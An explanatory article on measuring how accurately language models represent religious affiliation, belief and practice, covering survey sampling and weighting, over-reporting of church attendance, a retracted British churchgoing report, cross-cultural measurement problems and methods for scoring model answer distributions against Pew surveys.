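# Measuring how accurately language models represent religious belief and practice

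## What it means for a language model to represent religion

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about scripture, fasting, conversion and their neighbours' beliefs. Together, the replies give a picture of religious people, including what Muslims believe about the afterlife, how often Catholics go to Mass and how many Americans have no religion. Researchers in computer science and the social sciences now check that picture against evidence about real believers.

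Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys. In a typical test, a researcher asks a model survey questions and compares its answers with those people gave. Other tests count how often a model's invented characters belong to each religion, look for stereotypes, or record whether a chatbot mentions religion when somebody asks for advice. The word "represent" has two meanings in this work. A model represents Hindus when it describes them, and also when a researcher uses its answers in place of theirs.

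### Affiliation, belief and practice

Survey researchers usually divide religion into at least affiliation, belief, and practice. Affiliation is the religion people say they belong to, belief is what they hold to be true, and practice is what they do, such as praying, attending services, fasting, and keeping rites. People often have one or two of these without the others.

Take a woman of 50 in Lisbon whose parents had her baptised and who gives her religion as "Catholic" on forms. She doubts that God exists. She goes to church at Christmas and for funerals, avoids meat on Good Friday because her mother did, and lights a candle every year on the day her father died. She is Catholic by affiliation and close to agnostic by belief, and her practice falls in between. A questionnaire that covered only affiliation would put her in the same category as a neighbour who attends Mass every morning.

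Conversely, some unaffiliated people pray. Surveys class people as unaffiliated if they name no religion, so the group includes atheists, agnostics and those who answer "nothing in particular". Researchers who want a single number often combine several answers into a score for religiosity, meaning how religious a person is. The woman in Lisbon would score near the middle, alongside people who gave quite different answers.

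A model can state the number of Catholics in Portugal correctly and still be badly wrong about what they believe, so any claim that a model represents Catholics accurately has to specify the dimension, such as population size or belief.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual conversion, known as softmax, is:

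P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the score for token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of an answer of several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

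Suppose a researcher asks a model how often it prays and offers four replies: A for daily, B for weekly, C for less often and D for never. The model might assign a probability of 0.55 to A, 0.20 to B, 0.15 to C and 0.10 to D. If the researcher samples 1,000 replies, about 550 will be A. This spread over the options is called the model's opinion distribution, and the same term is used for the share of people in a survey who choose each option. The survey share for A is the fraction of people who say they pray daily, while the model's 0.55 is the probability that it produces the letter A after that particular text. Researchers who compare the two assume that they are comparable. This assumption is often useful, and much of the dispute in this field is about when it holds.

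The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. This text covers religion in sermons, encyclopaedia articles, news reports, novels and forum arguments. The people who write a great deal about religion, such as clergy, converts, polemicists and people who have left a faith, are not a random sample of religious people. A grandmother who says the rosary every day but never posts online appears in the text only if someone else describes her.

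In instruction tuning, which comes afterwards, developers train the model further on examples of requests with good responses, and usually also on ratings of its answers, until it behaves as an assistant that follows requests and safety rules. This also changes the probabilities of its replies. A tuned model asked about its own faith may put nearly all its probability on a reply that it is an AI and has no religion. A researcher who then accepts only A, B, C or D as an answer is measuring the little probability that remains. A test of a finished chatbot therefore partly measures its developer's decisions, and the same underlying model may give different results before and after tuning.

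### How a survey arrives at a figure

The figures on the other side of the comparison are estimates as well. A survey organisation cannot question everyone, so it questions a sample, and some groups answer more readily than others. Statisticians correct for this with weights. If y_i is 1 when respondent i prays daily and 0 otherwise, and w_i is that respondent's weight, the estimated share of the population that prays daily is:

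p = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

Suppose adults under 40 make up 40% of a country but only 200 of the 1,000 people in a survey sample. A quarter of the younger respondents and half of the older ones pray daily, so the unweighted share is (50 + 400) / 1,000, or 45%. To match the country's age mix, each younger respondent gets a weight of 2 (40% divided by 20%) and each older one a weight of 0.75 (60% divided by 80%). The weighted share is (2 × 50 + 0.75 × 400) / 1,000, or 40%.

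Five points is a large correction, and the headline figure doesn't show it. The same model giving the same answers would score differently against the raw count than against the weighted one. Weighting also corrects only the imbalances that statisticians know about, and surveys of religion have other kinds of error.

### What a researcher can ask a model to do

Studies in this field give models at least five different tasks. The same religious group can appear in all of them, but the source of the correct answer differs for each task.

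| Task | Example of a request | What to compare the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for itself | "How important is religion in your life?", with no person described | The answers of a whole population, if the model ought to resemble one |
| Answer as a described believer | "Answer as a Catholic woman of 40 who attends weekly" | The answers of survey respondents who fit the description |
| Estimate a share | "What percentage of Brazilian Catholics attend Mass weekly?" | The survey figure |
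| Write about people | "Write a story about a family in Lagos" | Population counts for the religions that appear, and a check for stereotypes |
| Give advice | "My father has died and I can't sleep. What should I do?" | What people in that position expect or find useful |

Researchers call the request in the second row a persona prompt. The first row differs from the others because a chatbot has no life in which religion could be important. Researchers still ask the question because the reply shows which way a model leans when it hasn't been told whom to speak for.

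Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 Catholics in some country attend Mass weekly. A model that states "30%" has estimated attendance correctly. Now suppose a researcher asks it to answer as each of 100 Catholics in turn, with no other detail in the prompt. If it always gives the likelier answer, it will say that none of them attend weekly, which is right for 70 of the 100 people but badly misstates the share who attend. If it instead answers "weekly" at random in 30% of cases, it gets the share about right but matches the real individual only about 58 times in 100 (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58). The first method is therefore better for predicting individuals, and the second for describing the group.

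"Accurate" therefore means little without a stated task and standard, and the standard need not be a survey. CEFE-AI (2026), a consortium of several universities that builds benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule), says it aims to measure how AI systems represent the world's faith traditions. It wants those systems to reflect faith "accurately, honestly, and respectfully". A survey can help assess accuracy, but it is much less help with respect, which somebody has to judge, and a Catholic and a former Catholic may judge the same paragraph differently. The consortium also says that it is no arbiter of a "single truth", which rules out scoring a model on whether its theology is correct.

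A benchmark from the Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Christian organisation, sorts AI platforms by whether their answers broadly guide readers toward Christian faith, guide them away from it, or give different traditions roughly equal space. This is a coherent thing to measure, and an evangelical parent may well want to know the result. But it does not measure whether a platform describes Christians correctly, so a model could describe them perfectly and still score badly.

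Advice needs yet another standard. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) covers a set of studies on grief, forgiveness, marriage, guilt and conversion, in which part of the standard was whether Americans expected religion to come up in the answer. Counting believers could not settle that, because most people in a country could be religious and still prefer that a chatbot leave God out of an answer about marriage. In an interview about this line of research, Sinai and Synapses, an organisation concerned with religion and science, asked what "fixed" would look like, a question that underlies all of these choices.

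### How much people ask chatbots about religion

ChatGPT received about 70 million requests about religion each week between September 2025 and September 2026, according to an analysis by its developer, OpenAI, reported in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). About 45% of these requests concerned Islam and 34% Christianity. Hindu topics made up 4%, Jewish topics 2% and Buddhist topics 1%. Questions about Islam increased near Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and questions about Christianity increased near Easter.

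Study of religious texts was the largest topic, at 22 million requests a week. Another 16 million were about practices and holidays, and a similar number were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Roughly 12 million messages a week, nearly half of those on Christianity, dealt with Bible passages.

These 70 million requests a week are a small share of all use. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives a total of more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or at least 17.5 billion a week, of which 70 million is about 0.4%. This percentage is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different dates and may not count the same unit. Still, 70 million requests a week is about 7,000 a minute.

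The percentages count requests rather than believers, and one student revising for an exam can send dozens. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out that some people may be asking about a faith other than their own. A tally of topics cannot by itself support OpenAI's statement that people are using AI to deepen their understanding of "their faith". The shares also don't match the sizes of the world's religious populations. Christians outnumber Muslims worldwide, and Hindus make up roughly 15% of humanity, but only 4% of the requests are about Hinduism. Differences in who uses ChatGPT and in what each religion gives people reason to look up could both contribute.

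The figures also depend on how OpenAI decided that a message was about religion, and about which one. Neither The Christian Post nor Christian Today gives the rule. The five named religions add up to 86%, which leaves nearly 10 million requests a week that may concern smaller faiths, several faiths at once, or religion in general. In *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, written for The Wild Hunt, a news site for modern Pagans, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asks how the company recognises and counts requests about minority practices. Someone has to decide whether a message about a solstice ritual or a tarot reading counts as religious, and a classifier that recognises the large traditions best will tend to undercount smaller ones.

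The kind of account may also matter. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regular release of usage statistics, draws on a sample of messages from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage for themselves, and excludes enterprise accounts. If the religion analysis used the same sample, it omits any use by a seminary or diocese under an institutional contract, as well as the use of scripture apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

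Counts of requests about religion probably miss the most among requests for practical advice. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is now the most common use of ChatGPT, at 28.1% of requests. Some of those requests come from people for whom faith bears on the answer, whether or not they mention it. For example, a count would most likely miss a request for advice on getting through the first month after a death, because the message is about grief.

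## How surveys measure religion and where their figures mislead

When a researcher scores a model against a survey, any error in the survey is counted as the model's error. Some of these errors are large. In the United States, about four times as many people say they attend services weekly as phone-location data shows attending weekly. In Britain, a well-known report of a sharp rise in churchgoing among young people relied on survey data that its publisher has since disowned.

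### The Pew surveys

Many tests of models use data from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation that polls on religion in the US and abroad. Pew runs its largest survey, the Religious Landscape Study, because the US census does not ask about religion. It has done so three times, in 2007, 2014 and 2023–24. *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest round, for which Pew mailed invitations to addresses picked at random from the Postal Service's list, a method called address-based sampling. Of the 36,908 people who took part, 25,250 answered online, 10,733 on paper and 925 by phone. The response rate was 20%.

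Random selection gave nearly every American adult a chance of being invited, but four in five of those eligible did not take part. Pew weights the answers by age, sex, race, education and other traits, but it has no census count of religions to check them against. If religious people are more willing to fill in a questionnaire than secular people of the same age and education, even the weighted figures will overstate how religious the country is, and a model that gives the correct figure would seem to understate it.

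Sampling also adds plain random error. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error for a share p is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 0.5 and n at 36,908, this gives a margin of about 0.5 percentage points. Pew reports 0.8, because unequal weights and the sample design make the estimates less precise. The ratio of the two margins, squared, is about 2.5, so the survey is roughly as precise as a simple random sample of 15,000 people. That is large enough to measure Catholics well, but Hindus are only 0.9% of the population. If they make up the same share of the sample, there are about 330 of them, and with the same loss of precision the margin grows to around 8 points. A model that exactly reproduced the true opinions of American Hindus would still miss the survey figures by several points on many questions. Random error therefore lowers the scores of good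 models, most of all for small faiths.

Between the large studies, Pew runs a smaller annual one with a similar design, the National Public Opinion Reference Survey. Pew invites people to answer online, then sends a paper form to those who have not replied, and since 2024 it has also offered the option of a phone call (Cooperman 2026, *Methodology*). The 2026 survey had a response rate of 30%, which *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (Cooperman 2026) describes as much higher than most polls now get.

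Researchers have also scored models against Pew's Asian surveys, which work differently. In India, interviewers spoke face to face with almost 30,000 adults in 17 languages in 2019 and 2020. In 2022 Pew surveyed about 13,000 people in Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Sri Lanka and Thailand, and in 2023 about 10,000 in Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. Interviewers visited people in some of these places and phoned them in others. They also asked about beliefs and practices that an American questionnaire would leave out, such as karma, the purifying power of the Ganges and offerings to ancestors.

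### One country by three measures

Pew Research Center's *Religious affiliation* has the newest American figures on affiliation, from the first half of 2026. Protestants make up 40% of adults, Catholics 21% and people of other faiths 9%. Another 28% are unaffiliated, and 2% gave no answer. Brumley (2026), in *Religious observance in US 'stable,' combined research says*, gives Pew's latest figure for daily prayer, and Catholic Standard's *Pew*, on the same research, gives one for attendance. Smith and colleagues' 2023–24 figures on belief are the most detailed.

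| Dimension | What people say | Share of US adults | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | They identify with a religion | 70% | Brumley |
| Belief | People have a soul or spirit as well as a body | 86% | Smith and colleagues |
| Belief | God or a universal spirit exists | 83% | Smith and colleagues |
| Belief | Heaven, hell or both exist | 70% | Smith and colleagues |
| Practice | They pray daily | 47% | Brumley |
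| Practice | They attend services at least monthly | 33% | Catholic Standard |

Nearly all Americans believe in a soul, but two thirds rarely or never attend religious services. A model that described a typical American as a believer who seldom goes to church would fit these numbers quite well, while one that assumed believers are churchgoers would do well on the belief questions and badly on attendance.

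Good surveys also disagree with each other. PRRI, a research institute that polls on religion and politics, surveyed 40,000 adults during 2025 and reported that 66% of Americans are Christian (PRRI, 2026), while Smith and colleagues put the share at 62%. The two surveys agree closely on the unaffiliated, at 28% and 29%. A model that put the Christian share at 66% would match PRRI's figure exactly but differ from Smith and colleagues' by four points, and nobody can tell from the surveys alone which figure is closer to the truth.

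### Attendance that people report but do not carry out

The best-documented error in surveys of religion concerns how often people attend services. *Identity as a Determinant of the Overreporting of Church Attendance in Canada* (Brenner, 2012) used a 2005 Canadian phone survey that measured attendance twice for the same people. Early in the interview, respondents recounted what they had done on a particular day (a time diary). Near the end, they said how often they had attended services over the past year. Respondents had little reason to present themselves as churchgoers in the diary, since its questions were about their day and not about religion.

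Brenner looked at the 2,816 people whose diary day was a Sunday. About 19% of them said they attended services at least weekly, but Brenner found that 54% of this group had reported no service that day.

Missed Sundays explain little of the gap between claimed attendance and the diaries. If everyone who claimed weekly attendance went nine Sundays in ten, and the further 11% who said "at least once a month" went one Sunday in four, about 20% of the sample would have been at a service on the diary day, but 12% recorded being at one.

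After Brenner allowed for denomination, language and region, people who called their religious beliefs very important had 47 times the odds of over-reporting attendance, compared with people who gave religion little or no importance. Part of that ratio arises simply because hardly anyone who finds religion unimportant claims to attend weekly. But among people who did claim weekly attendance, the importance they gave religion did not distinguish those who had gone from those who had not. Brenner's explanation is that both groups took a question about behaviour as one about who they are, and answered that they are churchgoing people.

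Over-reporting may extend beyond churches. *Testing the veracity of self-reported religious practice in the Muslim world* compares surveys with time diaries to estimate how much people over-report prayer in Pakistan, the Palestinian territories and Turkey. In a New Hampshire Public Radio discussion of this research (2014), the presenters described such answers as aspirations: a man who says he prays five times a day may mean that he wishes he did.

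Phone data give a still lower figure for attendance. Pope (2024), in *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, followed the locations of about 2.1 million American smartphones from April 2019 to February 2020 and counted visits to places of worship on each religion's main day of worship. Pope classed phone owners as weekly attenders if they made such a visit in at least 36 of 47 weeks. By this measure 5% attended weekly, while 22% say in surveys that they do. For monthly attendance the figures were 21% by phone and 30% by survey. When Pope counted visits on any day, including trips to church preschools, the weekly share rose to 9%, which he treats as an upper bound.

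Phone data also miss some worshippers. The demographer Lyman Stone objected that worshippers leave their phones at home and that reception inside church buildings may be poor. In *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance*, Pope (2024) agreed that these problems exist but disagreed about their size, citing a survey in which 87% of regular worshippers said they always or almost always take their phones with them. The same phone data predicted crowds at baseball games almost exactly but undercounted basketball crowds and cinema audiences by about 30%.

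A loss of that size would affect the weekly figure more than it may seem. Someone who attends in 45 of the 47 weeks, but whose phone registers three quarters of the visits, is recorded in about 34 weeks and drops out of the weekly group. Some outside evidence also suggests an undercount. Pope estimates that 45 million Americans, or roughly 14% of the population, attend in a typical week, whereas the government's time-use survey for 2019 put attendance on a typical Sunday at 19%. The true share of weekly attenders is probably between 5% and 22%, and the diary evidence gives good reason to doubt the top of that range.

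Gallup, a polling company, accepts that people may over-report how often they attend church but warns against dismissing their answers, since a low count of people in church on a given Sunday can understate how much worship matters to Americans. This is a fair defence of the attendance question as a measure of worship's importance, but a weaker one of its use to estimate actual attendance.

How over-reporting affects a model's score depends on the task. If a researcher asks a model to answer as a survey respondent would, the poll's 22% is the right target, exaggeration included. If the researcher asks how many Americans attend weekly, and the true figure is nearer 10%, a model that correctly answers 10% loses 12 points, while one that has memorised the poll result gets full marks.

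Survey comparisons between groups are more reliable than totals, though only for some kinds of group. *Investigating the Effect of Bias in Survey Measures of Church Attendance* compares surveys with time diaries across 14 countries and four decades, and finds that the links between attendance and demographic traits are similar in both. A test of whether a model correctly identifies which demographic groups attend more should therefore remain valid despite over-reporting.

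Comparisons between religions may be unreliable because some groups over-report attendance more than others. In Brenner's Canadian data, the odds of over-reporting were twice as high for Catholics as for Protestants. In American surveys, Catholics who attend weekly outnumber Latter-day Saints who do by about five to one, but in Pope's phone data there are slightly more Latter-day Saints. Some of the difference arises because Pope counted only Sunday visits for Catholics, many of whom attend Mass on Saturday evening instead. Even so, a model that ranked the two groups by number of weekly attenders could be right by one source and wrong by the other.

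### Interviewers, paper and screens

People also answer differently when they are speaking to an interviewer. In 2014 Daniel Cox, Robert Jones and Juhem Navarro-Rivera, then at PRRI, asked one sample of Americans about religion by phone and another the same questions online. By phone, 36% said they attended religious services weekly or more often, compared with 31% online. The difference was larger for those who said they seldom or never attended, at 30% by phone and 43% online. People seem to find it easier to admit that they don't attend when no interviewer is listening. Survey researchers call the tendency to give respectable answers social desirability bias.

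Pew faced this problem when it changed its own methods. It ran the 2007 and 2014 landscape studies entirely by phone, while 97% of respondents in 2023–24 answered online or on paper. The Christian share fell from 78% to 62% between the first study and the last, and the switch could in principle account for part of a fall like that. Pew therefore ran a separate national phone survey alongside the new study, using questions from earlier rounds, to see which results it could still compare. Smith and colleagues note that the switch has a large effect on some questions and little or none on others, so no single correction works for all of them.

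Language models are trained on text that includes decades of reports on phone polls. If a model repeats the attendance rates in those reports, a researcher who scores it against a recent online survey will conclude that it overstates attendance, even if it has reproduced its sources accurately. Respondents in the Asian surveys also spoke to an interviewer, while most Americans in the recent studies did not, so if a model fits Vietnam less well than the United States, some of the difference may come from how Pew administered the questions.

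### Panels that anyone can join

Random sampling is slow and expensive, so many polling companies use opt-in panels, whose members sign up themselves and usually earn small rewards for answering. These panels can produce badly misleading figures, as a recent British case shows.

In 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report that drew on opt-in surveys by the polling company YouGov. Monthly churchgoing among people aged 18 to 24 had apparently risen from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). Christian Today's *Christians take stock after withdrawal of Bible Society's ‘Quiet Revival’ report* gives a rise from 8% to 12% among all adults.

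By contrast, Pew Research Center found that in the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses random samples, the share of people aged 18 to 34 who were Christian churchgoers fell from 8% in 2018 to 6% in 2024. The age bands differ, so the comparison is rough, but a fourfold rise among the youngest adults should have been visible. Pollsters and social scientists said so at the time. The Bible Society asked YouGov to check the results, and Premier Christianity reports that YouGov repeatedly assured the society that they were sound.

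YouGov has systems to keep out people who live outside the UK, answer more than once or click at random. In early March 2026 the Bible Society learned that significant parts of these systems had not worked during the 2024 survey, as The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* reports. YouGov also found respondents it now considers fraudulent. On 26 March the society said that the sample was faulty and that nobody should rely on the report any more, and YouGov's chief executive apologised, according to Church Times' *Bible Society says its Quiet Revival report was based on a ‘faulty’* (2026). The society has since told Psephizo that it plans to repeat the survey with YouGov later in 2026 with the safeguards on (*What has happened to the Quiet Revival?*).

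A little arithmetic helps to explain why bad respondents do the most damage to figures for rare behaviour. Suppose that 4% of young adults really attend monthly, and that a fraction f of the panel answers a yes-or-no question by coin toss. The survey will then show:

observed share = (1 − f) × 0.04 + f × 0.5

If f is 10%, the result is 8.6%, more than double the true figure. If f is 26%, the result is 16%. These values of f are illustrative, because YouGov has not published enough data to work out the real one. Respondents who answer by coin toss would hardly change a figure that was already close to 50%.

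A researcher who had used the 2024 data as an answer key would have marked down any model that put monthly churchgoing among young Britons at 5% or 6%. The withdrawn figure could also affect models directly, because news articles and sermons repeated it for about a year, and training text that stops before March 2026 includes those articles but not the retraction.

Young adults are also hard to measure with random samples, though for different reasons. In Pew's latest American data, 41% of people aged about 18 to 22 attend services at least monthly, compared with 27% of those aged about 23 to 26. Catholic Standard reports Pew's warning that people who have just become adults are hard to reach because they are moving between their parents' homes, college and first jobs, and that any one sample includes few of them. Pew doesn't know whether the higher figure marks a lasting change or a temporary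 one, so it would be unwise to fault a model for missing it.

### Wording

Small differences in a question can change the result by ten points or more. According to Brumley, a recent Pew survey found that 34% of Americans had attended a religious service in person in the past month, while 45% had either attended in person or taken part online or through television. Counting remote participation as attendance therefore raises the figure by 11 points, but a researcher who asks a model only whether people "attended a service" hasn't specified whether to count it.

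Pew's usual attendance question begins with "Aside from weddings and funerals", and in the survey that Pope used for comparison, 46% of people said they attended at least once a year, not counting those events. In the phone data, which can't exclude funerals or concerts, 73% visited a place of worship on its main day at least once. On this measure, more people seem to attend than say they do, but much of the gap is probably due to the two figures counting different things.

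Pope also compared eight sources of American data on religion. The share of people who say they attend religious services at least yearly ranged from 45% to 65%, and the weekly share from 22% to 30%. The share with a religious affiliation was between 63% and 79% when researchers asked individuals, but only 49% in the 2020 US Religion Census, which asks religious bodies how many adherents they have. The census may miss people who call themselves Baptists, for example, but don't appear in any congregation's records.

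Answers about belief depend on a question's wording at least as much as answers about attendance do. Rewording a question on the Eucharist once changed how many Catholics appeared to accept their church's teaching. When a researcher shortens a survey question to fit a prompt, the model answers a slightly different question from the one people answered. This mismatch usually lowers the model's score, though it can raise it by chance.

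### "Religion" in Chinese and Japanese

Translation creates a harder version of the same problem. Japanese writers settled on *shūkyō* to translate the Western term "religion" in the second half of the nineteenth century, when treaties and Christian missions had made such a word necessary. Chinese writers adopted the same characters as *zongjiao*. Both words suggest an organisation with doctrines and members, and many people who visit temples and tend family graves do not think they have one.

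Pew's *Measuring Religion in China* (2023), which compiles results from Chinese academic surveys, reports that only about 10% of Chinese adults identify with a religion. Yet about a third believe in Buddha or a bodhisattva (an enlightened being who helps others), and about three quarters visited a family grave within a year. In Pew's East Asian survey, 42% of Japanese adults reported no religion, while 70% had offered food, water or drinks to their ancestors in the past year. Even if the other 58% had all made such offerings, at least 12% of adults must have done so while reporting no religion.

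If a model is asked what share of Chinese adults are religious and answers 70% because it counts practices such as visiting graves and burning incense, its answer will be 60 percentage points too high against the affiliation question. An answer of 10% would match the affiliation figure, but if the model also described the other 90% as people without rites or gods, it would give a false account of the country. The language of the prompt may matter as well, because the English word "religion" is broader than the word Japanese respondents heard.

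### The unaffiliated

The same kind of misunderstanding can arise inside the United States, where headlines often group the unaffiliated together as "nones". Smith and colleagues report that 5% of American adults are atheists, 6% are agnostics and 19% are "nothing in particular", for a total of 29% after rounding. About two thirds of the unaffiliated therefore chose "nothing in particular", the vaguest of the three options.

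The headline figures imply a minimum share of believers among the religiously unaffiliated, who make up 29% of Americans. Since 83% of Americans believe in God or a universal spirit, at most 17% do not. Even if all of that 17% were unaffiliated, another 12% of Americans would be unaffiliated believers, or about four in ten of the unaffiliated. The same calculation for belief in a soul gives at least 15% of the population, or about half of the unaffiliated. The real shares are higher if any Protestants or Catholics lack the belief, as some surely do.

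In other countries the category contains a different mix of people. In Vietnam, nearly half of adults say they have no religion, but about nine in ten of them had recently made offerings to their ancestors.

If a researcher asks a model to answer as an unaffiliated American and it answers as an atheist every time, each reply will look consistent and sensible, but its answers on the existence of the soul will be at least 50 percentage points off the survey figure. A single score for "the unaffiliated" also hides which of the three groups the model gets wrong. Atheists are the smallest of these groups, but they have probably written far more than their share of the text about having no religion.

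### Scales that fit some religions better than others

A religiosity score built from attendance, prayer and the stated importance of religion works fairly well for Protestants, whose main act of worship is a weekly service in a public building. It works less well for a Hindu woman who lights a lamp at her household shrine every morning and goes to a temple for festivals. She would have to answer "a few times a year" to the attendance question, and would score as less religious than a Baptist who goes to church every Sunday but rarely thinks about God during the week.

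Pope had difficulty defining a worship visit for the phone study. He could use Sundays for most Christians, Fridays for Muslims, and Friday evening to Saturday for Jews, but he had to accept any day of the week for Hindus and Buddhists. The data did not include worship at home.

Lists of beliefs have the same weakness. In Pew's Indian survey, 77% of Hindus and 77% of Muslims said they believe in karma. An American questionnaire with items on heaven, hell and the Bible would have missed this shared belief. A model whose training data on Islam came mainly from books of doctrine might well produce the answer that Muslims reject karma, and researchers could detect the mistake only with a survey that included karma.

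Statisticians test for this kind of problem under the name of measurement invariance, which means that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. The usual model treats the answer of person i in country g to one question as:

x_ig = τ_g + λ_g × η_ig + error

Here η is the person's religiosity, which nobody observes directly. The loading λ measures how strongly the answer rises with religiosity, and the intercept τ is the expected answer when η is zero. If λ is the same in every country, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether religiosity rises with age. To compare country averages, they need τ to be the same as well.

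Two countries could have the same average religiosity, 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, with λ equal to 1 for both prayer and attendance. In the first country both intercepts are 0, so people average 7 on each question and their combined score is 7. In the second, women mostly worship at home, so the intercept for attendance is −3. People there average 7 on prayer and 4 on attendance, and their combined score is 5.5. They look much less religious than people in the first country, even though their average religiosity is the same.

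Alisa Remizova, Maksim Rudnev and Eldad Davidov checked for this in the sixth wave of the World Values Survey, a set of national surveys in some 60 countries that researchers often use to test language models. No single measure of religiosity worked across all the countries. They found four shorter versions that each worked approximately within one group of countries, with some countries in more than one group. Questions on prayer, the importance of religion and confidence in religious institutions worked more consistently across countries than the rest.

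This affects some model tests more than others. If a researcher compares a model's answers with Indonesian answers to a single question, the comparison holds whether or not Indonesians understand the question as Germans do. But if the researcher combines questions into a religiosity score and reports that the model is closer to Germans than to Indonesians, part of that difference may come from the intercepts, which could make the model look closer to either country than it is. The researcher can't detect this from the score alone and has to run the invariance test.

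### Whether "religion" is a Protestant category

Some scholars think better questions cannot solve the problem, because it lies in the idea of religion itself. The anthropologist Talal Asad argued in *Genealogies of Religion* (1993) that modern Westerners treat religion as a matter of private belief, and that this view developed in Christian Europe, especially since the Reformation. In many other places and times, discipline, law, ancestry and ritual have mattered more than accepting particular doctrines.

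Applied to surveys, the argument is roughly that Pew's question, "What is your present religion, if any?", assumes that a person has one religion at a time and could change it later. This suits a Methodist who has become a Catholic much better than a Japanese family who take a newborn to a Shinto shrine, bury their grandparents with Buddhist rites, and see no conflict between the two. On this view, "no religion" in Japan is partly a product of the questionnaire, and a model that reproduces the figure has learned a Western habit of sorting people.

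Survey researchers have accepted much of this criticism and have responded mainly by changing their questions. In its report on China, Pew warns readers about the word *zongjiao* and gives figures for burning incense, visiting graves and believing in particular deities alongside those for affiliation. In its East Asian survey, Pew also asked about offerings to ancestors, whatever religion people gave. Researchers still have practical reasons to keep the affiliation question. It lets them follow change over decades, and in the United States the answers are clearly informative about people's lives, since they go along with large differences in prayer, attendance and politics.

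The reply is convincing for the newer surveys, where a researcher can set affiliation aside and score a model directly on rites and beliefs. It is less convincing for the older surveys, which contain few such questions. And a researcher who divides respondents into Buddhists, Christians and the unaffiliated before scoring the model on each group still relies on the affiliation question.

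## Turning a model's answers into a distribution and scoring it against a survey

A survey gives the share of people who chose each answer to a question. To score a model against it, a researcher needs the model's share for each answer and a formula for the distance between the two sets of shares. The score depends on the formula and on the method used to get the model's shares. On the same questions, GPT-4 can do much better or much worse than random guessing when only that method changes.

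### The standard procedure

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set out the procedure that most later studies follow. They tested nine models on 1,498 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a large group of Americans who regularly answer Pew's surveys. The steps are:

1. Take a multiple-choice question from the survey and label its options A, B, C and so on.
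2. Give the model the question and the options, with no description of who should be answering.
3. Read off the probability that the model's next token is each of the letters, and rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Work out the share of respondents who chose each option, using the survey's weights.
5. Measure the distance between the two distributions, turn it into a score and average the scores over all questions.

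*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) applied the same steps to Pew's surveys of religion in 12 Asian countries and territories, with the questions in English and in local languages.

The rescaling in step 3 can hide how little probability a tuned model assigns to the answer letters. If asked how important religion is in its life, the model might give 0.90 to "As", the first word of "As an AI", and 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 to the letters for the four options. Rescaling turns these last four into an opinion distribution of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. This resembles the answers of a fairly religious country, but it is based on only a tenth of the model's probability. Researchers can check for this by reporting the total probability on the letters before rescaling. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) did so in *SIMBENCH* for base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and found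 totals as high as 0.98 even for a very small model.

Companies that sell access to a model may also report probabilities for only its few most likely tokens, so an unlikely answer option can have no reported probability. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, could see probabilities for only the top five tokens from OpenAI's models. They gave each missing option the lower of the smallest probability they could see and the probability left over from the top five.

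### Token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated percentages

Reading token probabilities gives the whole distribution from one query, but tuned models tend to put almost all the probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an early tuned model from OpenAI, typically gave one answer a probability above 0.99, even on topics that divide Americans.

A researcher can instead ask the question many times and count the replies. If each reply is a single letter, each letter's share of the replies approaches its token probability, so sampling takes more computation and adds random error. Sampling is more useful when the model writes a sentence or reasons before it answers, because the first token is then a poor predictor of the final choice. The researcher then needs a rule, or a second model, to sort the replies into the survey's options.

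Sampling results also depend on temperature, a number by which the software divides the tokens' scores before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values make them more even. For example, a temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 0.86, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02 into about 0.61, 0.21, 0.09 and 0.09. Near 0, the model gives its most likely answer every time, so 1,000 samples contain no more information than one.

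The third method is to ask the model for the distribution directly. Hu and colleagues tell the model that it is a group of people with certain characteristics and ask what percentage of the group would choose each option. They ask for whole numbers that add up to 100, and rescale the numbers if they don't.

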